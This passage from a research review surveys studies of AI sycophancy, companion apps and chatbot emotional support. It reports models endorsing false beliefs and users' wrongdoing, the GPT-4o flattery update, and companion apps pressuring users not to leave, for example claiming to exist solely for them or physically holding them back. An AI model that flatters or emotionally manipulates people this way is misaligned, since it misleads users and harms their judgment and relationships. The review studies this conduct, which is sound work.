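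Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the questions. Without these remarks, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief. In one example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

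Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. Although the warm versions were more likely to give wrong answers, they still performed normally on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored lower on the knowledge test. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be.

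People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns from human writing may learn to do the same. The questions were mostly about facts and medicine, but Ibrahim and colleagues also report early signs that the warm models wrongly affirmed users more often in personal situations. Commercial developers may train their models more carefully.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It acknowledged in a post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

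OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked helpful, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. The episode fits the account by Sharma and colleagues, except that the feedback came from users' ratings in the app instead of paid raters' comparisons.

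OpenAI withdrew the update and restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model many people had grown fond of. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and it soon brought the older model back for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an analysis of Reddit posts that found a backlash to the GPT-5 change, although users showed stronger signs of loss when Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app.

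### Pressure at the goodbye

A companion can also try to keep people talking without agreeing with them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

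Five of the six apps answered goodbyes with emotional pressure, on average 37.4% of the time. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never pressured users to stay. It offers support for well-being, sold no premium extras at the time and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, or described it physically holding the user back.

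To see whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned the companion's reply. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's answer to the goodbye | Average stay (seconds) | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
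| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people chatting longer, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. When the companion hinted at a secret, people stayed out of curiosity, while anger at the companion led some to send a few more messages. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

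The friendly goodbye gave people nothing to answer, while most of the other replies invited a response. An innocent question might have delayed people too, so some of the difference in delay may come from ordinary politeness. The experiments also don't show that anyone became dependent, since the longest average delay was only about 80 seconds, after a chat that people were paid to have.

De Freitas later suggested that a companion that acts hurt appeals to people's urge to look after others. On this view, a user who leaves gives up comfort and also abandons someone who seems to be in need. The experiment offers little support for this, because the plea "I exist solely for you" worked least well and guilt explained none of the extra time. But participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas expects the effect to grow with attachment.

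Companies may have little commercial reason to drop the subtler tactics. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who read the possessive or needy replies said they would be much more likely to stop using the app. Hinting that there was more to say kept people longest and did not have this effect.

### Reducing flattery

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to flatter less, but this tends to overshoot or fail. Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to do less of each behaviour "when it is appropriate to do so". On general advice questions, the share of users' premises it accepted fell from about 94% to about 2%, compared with 60% for people. It also became more validating.

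Retelling the user's story in the third person reduced some kinds of flattery but not others. GPT-4o's validation of Reddit posters who were in the wrong fell from 76 points above the human rate to 32, but its acceptance of their framing rose slightly. When Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer less validating replies, its validation on general advice questions fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 below it, but the same method barely changed how often the model accepted a premise.

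OpenAI has trained against sycophancy on a larger scale. Its system card for GPT-5 (2025), a technical report on the model, describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. On ELEPHANT, GPT-5 was much more direct than GPT-4o and about half as likely to tell both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault. But it accepted unsupported assumptions more often than any of the other 10 models tested, including GPT-4o. The two models differ in many ways, so this training may not have caused either change. Anthropic has checked its model's behaviour in actual use. Its 2026 report, quoted in Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships.

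Rewording a user's message before the model answers may make the model less likely to accept the user's premises. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) varied how users phrased the same point. Models were more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question. Sycophancy increased as users sounded more certain, and it was higher when statements were in the first person. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling it not to be sycophantic.

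With this method, "My sister doesn't care about me" might become "Does missing my birthday dinner mean that my sister doesn't care about me?" A user could rephrase her own message this way, but she is unlikely to think of it when she is hurt and sure of her view. An app could do it for her without her noticing. The answer might then be fairer but less comforting, and it would address a question she hadn't asked.

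## Experiments with supportive conversations: mood and ways of thinking

To find out how an AI's replies affect people, researchers have to let them use a chatbot and question them before and after.

### Mood and loneliness

Some of the researchers who studied how AI companions respond to goodbyes also tested whether companions relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. One was chatting with "Jessie", an AI companion that ran on a version of GPT-3 and was instructed to be upbeat and talkative. All participants rated their loneliness before and after.

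| How people spent the 15 minutes | Number of people | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Size of the fall (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with the AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatting with the AI, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 (a rise) |

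These values of d compare each group with its own starting point. The AI companion did far better than doing nothing, partly because people who sat alone with their thoughts became lonelier. Loneliness fell 3.7 points more with the AI companion than with YouTube, which is a tougher comparison, but in groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

People had also expected to feel lonelier after talking to the AI than they did. They overestimated how lonely they would feel after watching YouTube too, but not after talking to a person.

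A second experiment lasted a week. Each day, 314 people rated their loneliness before and after a 15-minute chat with a GPT-4 version of the companion that remembered earlier conversations. Another 362 people rated their loneliness once a day without chatting. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). After chatting, people were also less lonely than the comparison group, and the difference was clear on four of the seven days.

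The benefit doesn't seem to have built up over the week. Loneliness declined in both groups, and at least as fast among the people who only answered the questionnaire. The 2026 version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, calls the reductions "momentary". UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 students in which a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence daily journal entry.

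People can feel happier immediately after talking with an AI than after writing in a journal. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared people who wrote journal entries on assigned topics with people who discussed each topic with a chatbot for about five minutes. Both groups began by writing about the topic, so their experiences differed only once the chatbot replied. People were happier after the chatbot conversations, and the advantage was largest for the topics that left journal writers least happy. This is better evidence that the replies themselves help, because the journal writers also had the relief of putting their troubles into words.

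### Why the conversations comfort people

In a later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness. A helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a helpful, friendly and empathetic one had the largest, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The chatbot's competence explained part of the difference, but feeling heard explained more.

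In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought had written it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, and the AI was also better at detecting their emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they realised that a message came from an AI.

A companion may not need to estimate people's emotions accurately for them to feel understood. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) had 19 people use a companion for two weeks, for a total of 1,093 sessions. The companion estimated their emotions from what they wrote, and they also rated their own emotions. The size of the companion's errors was only weakly related to how well people felt it understood them. They felt understood when it asked about their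 circumstances and acknowledged their feelings.

Knowing that the listener is a machine can also help. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, report six studies of 3,341 employed Americans dealing with minor slights and rudeness. Some imagined receiving support and others had real conversations. Participants worried less about being judged when support came from an AI rather than a person, and felt better as a result. They also tended to find the AI more empathetic than they had expected, which made its support seem more effective. That advantage could shrink as people get used to AI and expect more of it.

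Raveendhran and Foulk mainly tested whether AI or human support helped more, and they took their measurements immediately afterwards. Someone who knows they are talking to an AI may feel less heard, but also less ashamed of what they are saying.

People's own preferences matter too. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger who was also in the study, then randomly assigned them a partner regardless of their answer. The analysis covers 944 people, who texted for five minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or a stranger. On the whole, people rated the AI above the stranger only if they had said they preferred an AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference probably lay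 in how people received the replies.

*AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes five studies with 1,233 participants that compared messages by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with messages by people. The scenarios were everyday ones, such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The AI messages were more supportive and improved mood more in situations involving anger or fear. For sadness, AI and human messages did equally well. Adding or removing validation made no difference to how helpful a message was. Specific suggestions improved people's emotions whether a person or an AI wrote them.

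Yin and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that practical advice may do less to make someone feel heard. Both could be right, since a person can feel understood and still feel bad. The suggestions in the Manchester studies included breathing exercises, practical next steps, and step-by-step ways to reframe a thought, so some of their benefit may have come from what Rimé would call cognitive support.

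### Did people see their troubles differently?

Most of these measurements concern how people felt and what they thought of whoever was supporting them. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) had 100 employees of a large American technology company discuss a stressful work situation with a GPT-4o chatbot. They also asked the employees about the situation itself.

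The chatbot asked 11 questions, in sessions averaging 23 minutes. The first seven covered what had happened, which thought was most troubling, and how that thought made the person feel and act. The last four were about whether the trigger justified such strong feelings, whether it could be a challenge instead of a threat, what opportunities it might hold, and how this change of view might affect future reactions. The chatbot acknowledged the answers and asked for details, but had instructions not to offer advice or reinterpretations of its own.

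| Measure | Before | After | Statistically clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress about the situation (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.09 | Yes |
| Stress mindset (total of eight ratings) | 20.71 | 22.41 | Yes |
| How demanding the situation felt (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.28 | No |
| Ability to cope with it (1–5) | 2.97 | 3.14 | No |

"Stress mindset" is the belief that stress can help a person learn and grow instead of only doing harm. The other two beliefs are appraisals of how demanding the particular situation is and whether the person can handle it. So people left less stressed and with a better opinion of stress, but their view of the situation they faced did not clearly change.

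All four measures moved in the hoped-for direction, but there was no comparison group, and some people would have calmed down over 23 minutes anyway. The mindset result is also open to doubt because the chatbot had just asked people to describe their stress as an opportunity. Some may have guessed what answer the researchers wanted and given it to be polite.

The written comments suggest that some people did reconsider. One had arrived angry at unsupportive colleagues and came to wonder whether burnout was the real problem. Others mostly felt that the conversation confirmed what they already thought. One of them was glad to learn they had missed nothing, while another complained of "lots of validation" and wanted the chatbot to challenge them.

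Li and Shih, in *Managing Anger*, studied a situation closer to the woman's quarrel with her sister. They asked 1,208 American employees to describe a work incident that had made them angry, and then to discuss it with an expert in regulating emotions. The expert was always GPT-4o, but about half the participants believed it was a woman called Emily Carter. It encouraged everyone to reinterpret the incident, for example by considering that a difficult colleague might have personal problems. For about half the participants, it also validated their anger and said it shared their feelings.

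Average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, it fell by 1.18 points with validation and 0.92 without, a difference of about d = 0.2. Validation made no clear difference to their negative feelings in general.

When the AI offered no validation, anger fell by 1.24 points among people who thought it was human, compared with 0.92 among those who knew it was an AI. This difference may overstate the effect of knowing it was an AI, because Li and Shih excluded 87 people who didn't believe Emily Carter was real, which could have left an unusually trusting group.

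Li and Shih asked participants how angry they were and what they thought of their conversation partner, but not whether they now judged the colleague differently. Participants' anger may have fallen because they accepted the kinder interpretation, or because they calmed down while telling someone about the incident. Comparing the groups can't show which, since the AI encouraged all of them to reinterpret the incident. The experiment does show that validation need not get in the way of a challenge, because anger fell slightly further when the AI offered both.

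### Conversations designed to change a belief

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, built a chatbot to find and question the beliefs that keep people unhappy after a relationship ends, such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough". A model told both to comfort and to challenge people tends only to comfort them, so the researchers split the work between two calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One wrote each reply, and the other checked whether the chatbot had identified a harmful belief, challenged it and led the person to consider another explanation. The chatbot couldn't move on to other explanations until it had identified such a belief.

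They randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and Britain either to one session of about 20 minutes or to a survey alone. The breakups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average. Seven days after the session, scores on a questionnaire about breakup distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the survey group, an effect size (d) of 0.70 favouring the chatbot. A month after the session, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points, and d was 0.26. The chatbot group had kept its gains while the survey group narrowed the gap, so the session may mainly have sped up a recovery already under way. About a third of participants had dropped out by the seventh day, and if people the chatbot hadn't helped were more likely to leave, the true effect is smaller.

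The seven-day result is impressive for a single conversation. But because the survey group had no conversation, the trial can't show whether people benefited from reframing their beliefs or from 20 minutes of sympathetic attention. The chatbot group also saw a personal "recovery score", which could have influenced their later answers. Menzel and colleagues say the next trial should compare their chatbot with one that is only supportive.

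Some evidence suggests that beliefs changed. People in the chatbot group were 44 percentage points more likely to report a sudden insight, and this accounted for about a third of the effect on distress. One participant realised, "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship". But a yes-or-no question about insight is a poor substitute for asking people, before and after, how much they blame themselves.

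In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used a better comparison and measured the belief directly. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in, give their reasons, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then received the reasons and the rating, with instructions to argue the person out of the theory. The comparison group had an equally long exchange with the same AI about a neutral topic. The two experiments included 2,190 believers in total.

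After three rounds of discussion lasting about eight minutes, belief had fallen by 21% in the first experiment, compared with 1% in the comparison group, and by 19% in the second, compared with 3%. These effects were large (d = 1.15 and 0.79), and in the first experiment belief was no higher two months later. Both groups talked with an AI, so the arguments must account for nearly all of the difference.

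A short conversation with an AI can change a firmly held factual belief. It might be harder to change a belief about oneself or one's family. The effect was smaller when the theory was central to the person's view of the world, although even when it was most important, belief fell by about 6 points more than in the comparison group. GPT-4 Turbo could also draw on published evidence, which doesn't exist for a family quarrel.

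### What an unchanged belief can show

Suppose a supportive chat improves the woman's mood but leaves her just as sure that her sister doesn't care. Perhaps the AI gave her reasons to reconsider and she rejected them. Perhaps it gave her none, so her belief was never tested. Or perhaps people in her position become slightly less sure on average, but the study was too small to detect it.

A second group that talks to a more challenging AI can help distinguish the first two explanations. If the same belief changes in that group, it was open to change and the supportive AI had not tried to change it. If it doesn't change there either, it is probably resistant. Ruling out a small change requires a large enough study.

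In the workplace study, the chatbot encouraged people to see their stress as a challenge, and the clearest change in belief was in their view of stress. It didn't ask whether their workload was as heavy as it seemed, so it is unsurprising that ratings of demand barely changed. Those ratings are therefore weak evidence of how firmly people held their view of the workload.

The study was also small. Perceived demand fell by 0.12 points on average, with a margin of error of about ±0.16. The true change could be anywhere from a slight rise to a fall of 0.28, which is about as large as the measured fall in stress. The data therefore can't establish that stress fell while perceived demand did not.

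Such a result is only weak evidence that the chatbot has no effect on perceived demand. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chatbot has no effect and that it has a small one, equal to 0.2 standard deviations of the change. With 100 people and the usual 5% significance threshold, a study will find no clear change 95% of the time if there is no effect and about 49% of the time if there is a small one. By Bayes' rule, finding no clear change raises the probability of no effect from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.49), or about 66%.

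An average can also stay the same when people change in opposite directions, as in Batista and Griffiths' model. In the workplace study, changes in perceived demand varied as much from person to person as changes in stress did. Some of that variation is noise, since people rarely answer a single question identically twice. But some people may have come to see their problem as smaller, and others as larger.

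A stronger test would randomly assign people to an AI that comforts them, an AI that challenges them, or a chat about a neutral topic, and measure the same appraisal in everyone before and after the conversation. It would need almost 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between two groups. Nils and Rimé's film experiment similarly separated comfort from reframing, but with far fewer people.

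Beliefs can also change when nobody argues for the change. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants who received five minutes of support from an AI rated its ability to give emotional support much higher than they had expected (d = 0.91). After the chat, those who had wanted a human partner rated the AI as highly as those who preferred an AI had rated it beforehand. The first ratings were expectations and the second described the chat itself, so part of the rise may reflect one pleasant conversation rather than a new opinion of AI in general.

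Shi and colleagues also asked participants whom they would choose to talk to next time. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70% chose an AI, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. Partners were assigned at random, so the conversation must have caused most of this gap. Before the conversations, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had preferred an AI. Talking to an AI therefore barely raised the preference for AI, while talking to a stranger made many people more willing to choose a human. People who talked to a stranger also found them much less judgemental than they had expected (d = 1.02).

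## Experiments with flattering AI: which beliefs move

Researchers study flattery by telling one AI to take the user's side and comparing it with another that does not. Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a single flattering conversation left people much surer that they had been right in a quarrel. In another, people who had twelve such conversations over three weeks were not clearly more certain of their views than people who had talked to a neutral AI.

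### Who was right in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. On general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' approval rate was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole where Reddit users had blamed the poster, the models approved 51% of the time. They also approved of 47% of harmful or dishonest acts, such as pretending to have sent documents earlier.

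The headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That number matches the average of these three figures, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points, apparently calculated as if people would never approve of the harmful acts.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels posted on Reddit, in which strangers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the strangers. In the third experiment, people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight messages. One version of the AI took their side about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other disapproved of what they had done.

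Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were with flattery than with disapproval.

| How participants got the reply | People | In the right (1–7) | Willing to repair (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it, in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
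| Read it, believing it came from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Discussed their own quarrel with the AI | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still substantial, when people discussed their own quarrels. Judging from the published margins of error, the effect size (d) was about 0.6 for feeling in the right and a little over 0.25 for willingness to repair. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

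A warm style made no clear difference to these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them about as much. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, and this may have mattered more. For example, a woman who hears only about her own hurt and strength has little reason to wonder whether her sister really was ill.

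People liked the flattering AI better. Across the experiments, they rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted it 6 to 9% more. In both the warmth experiment and the live chats, they were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", even when it had only repeated their own view.

After the live chats, people rated themselves at about 5.2 with the flattering AI and 4.2 with the disapproving one. Disapproval could account for some of that gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and they found that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

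Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they asked about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, partly because people's views of them could change fairly easily and partly to avoid upsetting anyone. Beliefs about a long family feud might change less.

Warning people about the flattery seems to do little to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering AI about a real quarrel. Some saw a banner throughout the chat that read, in part, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." They trusted the AI's integrity less than people who saw no banner (d = −0.18) and were less inclined to use it again, but they felt almost as much in the right (d = −0.08). A stronger warning about harm to relationships and well-being had about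 the same effect on how right people felt (d = −0.09).

Both differences could be due to chance. The margins of error reach about −0.2, so the banners may have helped slightly. Still, these people lowered their opinion of the AI but largely kept the opinion of themselves that it had encouraged. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, the informed user discounts what a flattering AI tells her.

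### Political views

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people. Unlike the quarrel experiments, these included a comparison chat with an AI about an unrelated topic.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to validate each participant's view and another to question it. A third version had no instructions, and a fourth talked about owning cats and dogs.

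Compared with an unrelated chat, the flattering AI made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the challenging AI made them 2.28 points less extreme, according to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. Flattery therefore accounted for only about half of the roughly five-point gap between the two groups. Flattery also raised certainty by 4.04 points.

These changes are small, but they came from one short conversation on a subject that most Americans have heard argued many times. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, so discussing gun control with an ordinary assistant may be less risky than these results suggest.

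The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effect of telling users they are right from the effect of giving them facts that support their views. People who talked to the flattering AI ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the challenging one, but only when the AIs gave facts. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended instead on whether the AI validated them.

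So people enjoyed the praise, but the selected facts changed their views. This fits Batista and Griffiths's model, in which an AI misleads people only through its choice of examples.

Talking to a flattering AI also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the flattering AI unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, although Rathje and colleagues had instructed both to take a side.

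### Three weeks of personal advice

The experiments on quarrels and politics each involved one reply or one short chat. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer and compared flattery with a neutral AI. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Because language models tend to flatter by default, the researchers had GPT-4o write a reply with no instructions about whose side to take, then used a second call to the model to remove any affirming language.

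For the longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks, and the AI remembered nothing between conversations. Participants chose from 16 personal topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers had written these so that the user was considering or had already done something unwise, which gave a flattering AI many chances to endorse a bad idea.

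People felt better after flattering conversations than after neutral or challenging ones. They also felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They were more certain of their views than people who talked to the challenging AI, but not significantly more than those who talked to the neutral one. The table compares the flattering and neutral groups on broader outcomes.

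| Outcome | Difference with flattering AI (d) | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | −0.20 | Yes |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's life | 0.11 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
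| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |

The findings of "no change" in humility and in how people compared themselves with the average person are stronger evidence than most such findings. The reported significance levels imply a margin of error of only about ±0.11 on each, so both effects are probably smaller than 0.2. The evidence is weaker on whether people came to think themselves better than the people in their lives, since that effect could be as large as about 0.23.

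Harry Reis argues that people who feel understood can more easily admit to being wrong. The flattering AI made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, but they didn't become humbler. Perhaps feeling understood by a machine doesn't have the same effect, or perhaps the AI's agreement cancelled the benefit.

People in the flattering group were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so the difference seems to lie in how people judged that time. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. In the flattering group, the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. That analysis is only suggestive, because the researchers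 controlled which AI people used, but not how understood they felt.

A separate study of 592 people suggests how this might begin. After one conversation about a personal problem, people who used the flattering AI expected to need more effort to get a friend, relative or partner they had chosen to understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough (d = 0.26). A woman who has just received full sympathy from an AI about a problem with her sister may put off calling a friend who would ask awkward questions.

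Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether satisfaction was lower because the flattering AI had turned people against whoever they were arguing with. In an additional study of 1,099 people, each had a single conversation with an AI about a conflict. Those who talked to the flattering AI did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

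### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement could come from the choice of comparison. In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues asked every AI group the same question about certainty. People who used the flattering AI were surer than those who used the challenging AI, but not clearly surer than those who used the neutral one. Similarly, much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found in how right people felt could come from disapproval lowering that feeling rather than flattery raising it.

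The choice of comparison can't explain everything, because flattery made political views more extreme even when Rathje and colleagues compared it with a chat about pets. A neutral AI may also influence people. If they read its replies as implicit approval, as Cheng and colleagues observed, both the neutral and the flattering AI could have made them surer of their beliefs, and comparing the two would miss that shared effect. Detecting it requires a group that rates the same belief without talking to an AI about it.

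Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included such a group. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided at once, chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary AI, or chatted with an AI instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

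The ordinary AI moved people towards the other side, even though it flattered them, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart, and the ordinary AI narrowed this gap by about a fifth. For the more flattering AI, the share of supporting considerations was 77%, and the gap stayed about as wide as it was without a chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the ordinary AI would widen the gap.

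A mostly one-sided AI can still mention a few things that the user had overlooked. People's choices moved closer together when the AI raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts, but longer chats made no difference. Extra flattery removed the benefit of talking to the AI, but it didn't make people's choices more extreme than if they had never asked. After talking to the ordinary AI, people were more confident that they had made the best decision for them, even though their choices had become less extreme, so a rise in confidence doesn't by itself show that someone's original view has hardened.

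These were economists' decision problems, for which the AI could often supply a fact or a calculation, and none involved a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral and other decisions, or between those with and without a correct answer. But a choice about $3 is very different from a family rift, so the results may not apply to personal conflicts.

The underlying model is a weaker explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues, Rathje and colleagues in their first experiment, and the warning-label study all used GPT-4o. The warning-label study's flattering instructions followed those of Cheng and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned people to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2, if anything, brought choices closer together.

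The instructions probably matter more. In the label study, the AI was told to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". In the three-week trial, the flattering AI was meant to agree with and support the user's views, which may be milder. Experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann and by Rathje and colleagues both suggest that stronger flattery has a larger effect. No experiment has yet compared the two sets of instructions directly, so it is unclear how much of the conflict the difference between them explains.

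Topic alone does not explain the results either, because both Cheng and colleagues and the study of 1,099 people asked about interpersonal conflicts, but only Cheng and colleagues found an effect. However, the two studies measured different beliefs. The woman could become surer that she was right to feel insulted without blaming her sister more, especially if she already blamed her completely. To separate this explanation from the effect of the comparison, researchers would have to ask about both beliefs in one experiment with a neutral AI.

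The results on self-image conflict, even though the question was nearly the same. Rathje and colleagues found that flattery made people more likely to think themselves better than average, while Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear change. Timing may explain the difference, since Rathje and colleagues asked about the effects of a brief chat and Ibrahim and colleagues compared surveys from the beginning and end of three weeks. A boost from one compliment could fade by the next day, or people could get used to compliments. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure self-image between the two surveys, so their trial can't test either possibility.

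The three-week study provides more evidence about certainty, which participants rated after every session. Their ratings stayed flat or declined slightly, so repeated flattery did not gradually make people surer. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people each had a single conversation, and those who talked to the flattering AI said it gave them more certainty than those who talked to the neutral AI did (d = 0.39). However, they were rating how much confidence and clarity about their next steps the AI had given them, not how sure they were of their view. People in Nils and Rimé's film experiment likewise tended to speak well of a comforting conversation even though it had not changed their measured beliefs.

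A fairer test would also include people who have a real quarrel but chat with the AI about something else. It would still not show whether beliefs about the AI itself change, as they have in other trials.

### Do people want more flattery?

People often prefer a flattering AI when they can choose. In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabeled and in random order. 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who preferred the challenging AI more often called its advice objective.

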